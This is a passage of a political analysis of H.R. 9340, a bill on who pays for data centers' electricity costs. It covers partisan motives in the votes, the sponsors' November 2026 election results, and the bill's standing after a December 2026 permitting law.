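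This could also explain, without reference to the election, why House and Senate Democrats acted differently. If House Democrats had defeated the bill under suspension, Republicans could have brought it back under ordinary rules and passed it with a simple majority. Senate Democrats could keep blocking it, so they had a realistic chance of getting something in return for letting it pass.

The later votes only partly support this explanation. Democrats got a binding rule within about two months, in a permitting law that their own negotiators had helped write, but most House Democrats voted against it. The House approved the bill 249-176 on December 1, with 46 Democratic votes, Blum reported. Many opponents objected to its environmental provisions, so their votes suggest that much of the party was unwilling to accept those provisions to get a mandatory rule, not that they had stopped caring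 about data center costs.

Thune's reasoning also applies to Republicans. Moreno blocked a binding rule in September, when passing it would have given Democrats a success before the election. After the election, Republicans supplied most of the votes for a law that included a binding rule. This isn't proof of bad faith, because they got faster permits in return and the law differs from Heinrich's original bill, but it is about as strong as the evidence against the Democrats.

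Thune was probably right that the Ohio race made Democrats less willing to let the bill pass, but wrong that they had no other reason. Blocking it served both their policy aims and their electoral interest, and for most of the 43 senators the vote can't show which mattered more. Husted told the Senate that the House's most liberal Democrats and most conservative Republicans had "all agreed it was good policy." He slightly overstated the agreement, since the three Democrats who voted no in the House are on the left of their party.

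### How the sponsors fared in November

Evans and Husted lost, and Castor won.

| Sponsor | Inside Elections rating in September | Result on November 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gabe Evans, Republican, Colorado | Toss-up | Lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Kathy Castor, Democrat, Florida | Tilt Republican | Beat Mike Beltran, leading 51.2 to 45.9 percent in a partial count |
| Jon Husted, Republican, Ohio | Toss-up | Lost to Sherrod Brown, trailing 46.6 to 48.5 percent with 88 percent counted |

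Rutinel, a former state legislator, defeated Evans after one term (Associated Press, *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House*, 2026). Doerfler called the margin decisive (*Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win*, 2026). Castor's lead comes from Commander (*Florida Democrats pull off shock wins as Republican redistricting backfires*, 2026), and the Ohio count from Stevenson (*Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*, 2026). These reports date from election night or the following hours, so the final percentages may differ.

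Sponsoring the bill didn't save the two Republicans, but the results are weak evidence of whether it helped or hurt them. Democrats did well across the country, including in the three races. Trump won Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024, so Brown's lead was a swing of about 13 points toward the Democrats. A swing that large, in a year when Democrats also gained Senate seats in North Carolina and Texas, probably had national causes.

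David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that "the biggest factor right now is that Trump’s popularity has plummeted." Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, gave more credit to Brown's campaign on affordability. Electricity bills are part of affordability, and Brown had spent months linking Husted to data centers, so the issue may well have moved some votes. The race was decided by about 2 points, so a small effect could have mattered.

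Castor also thought the technology industry had played a part in the Florida race, though by opposing her. On victory night, she said she had won despite efforts by "tech bros and polluters" to defeat her, according to WJNO's *Tampa Democrat Kathy Castor Returns To Congress Despite Redistricting* (2026). This was a candidate's own account of who opposed her campaign, and it doesn't explain why people voted as they did.

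None of this evidence separates the effect of data centers from that of voters' other concerns. Researchers could compare areas near new data centers with similar areas elsewhere, or ask a large sample of voters what changed their choice. Such research usually takes months, and even with a good comparison it would be hard to distinguish anger about data centers from anger about prices in general. The evidence is therefore too weak to show either that data centers lost Husted the seat or that they made no difference.

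### Where the bill stands in December 2026

As of December 6, H.R. 9340 had passed the House but not the Senate, and Congress had taken no major action on it since the failed vote of September 30. Congress spent its time after the election on the permitting bill instead. Trump signed that bill on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

The permitting bill included much of what H.R. 9340 was meant to do. According to Harder, the version that senators unveiled around the start of October would have required data centers to keep paying for equipment built for them even if they stopped buying power, and utilities to obtain financial guarantees before building it. H.R. 9340 has similar provisions, but only as a standard that states may decline.

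The October version was also broader in several ways:

- New data centers of 20 megawatts or more would have had to cover the incremental costs of generation, storage, transmission and distribution. H.R. 9340 starts at 100 megawatts.
- Regulators could have charged large data centers more than their incremental cost and used the difference to lower other customers' bills, a possibility that H.R. 9340 leaves unclear.
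- States could have treated data centers less favorably than other large industrial customers, which would have made lawsuits over discrimination harder to win.

The binding part of the law Trump signed seems to be mostly about transmission, so the rule on generation may be optional for states, as it would be under H.R. 9340.

Politicians have described the law more generously. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reports Wright as saying that anyone developing a data center must now supply power for it and make sure the surrounding community "does not see an increase in electricity prices." Whitehouse, one of the law's negotiators, said it would require "current and future data centers" to pay for grid upgrades without passing any costs to consumers. If Whitehouse is right about current data centers, the law goes further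 than H.R. 9340, which covers only new requests and contracts. But a rule that covers only grid upgrades can't guarantee that electricity prices won't rise.

The new law leaves little for H.R. 9340 to do. If states may decline the law's protections on generation costs, the hearings H.R. 9340 requires could still prompt some states to consider them. If the protections are binding, the hearings would mostly repeat what Congress has already decided. Senate Democrats have little reason in either case to provide the three votes the bill lacked in September.

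The bill also has little time left, because it will expire if it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The House's 417 votes would not carry over, so a member who wanted to revive the bill would have to introduce it again under a new number and get it through committee and both chambers. Of the three lead sponsors, only Castor will still be in Congress.

Democrats will control the next House, and their early statements suggest they want to go beyond H.R. 9340 rather than return to it. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Permitting bill heads to Trump’s desk as Democrats eye additional reforms* that they were already looking at further reforms before Trump had signed the permitting bill. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, focused on which power plants get built rather than who pays for them, warning that the administration would "pay a very high price" if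 it continued what he called a "political vendetta against solar and wind projects."

Other Democrats have proposals that deal with data centers directly. Dingell's December bill would make developers pay for water systems as well as electricity. Pallone, who wants a national moratorium, would normally become chairman of the committee that approved H.R. 9340. The party has not settled on one plan. Any new law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Castor could offer the must-consider standard again as a compromise, but she called it a first step in July, and Congress has since gone further.
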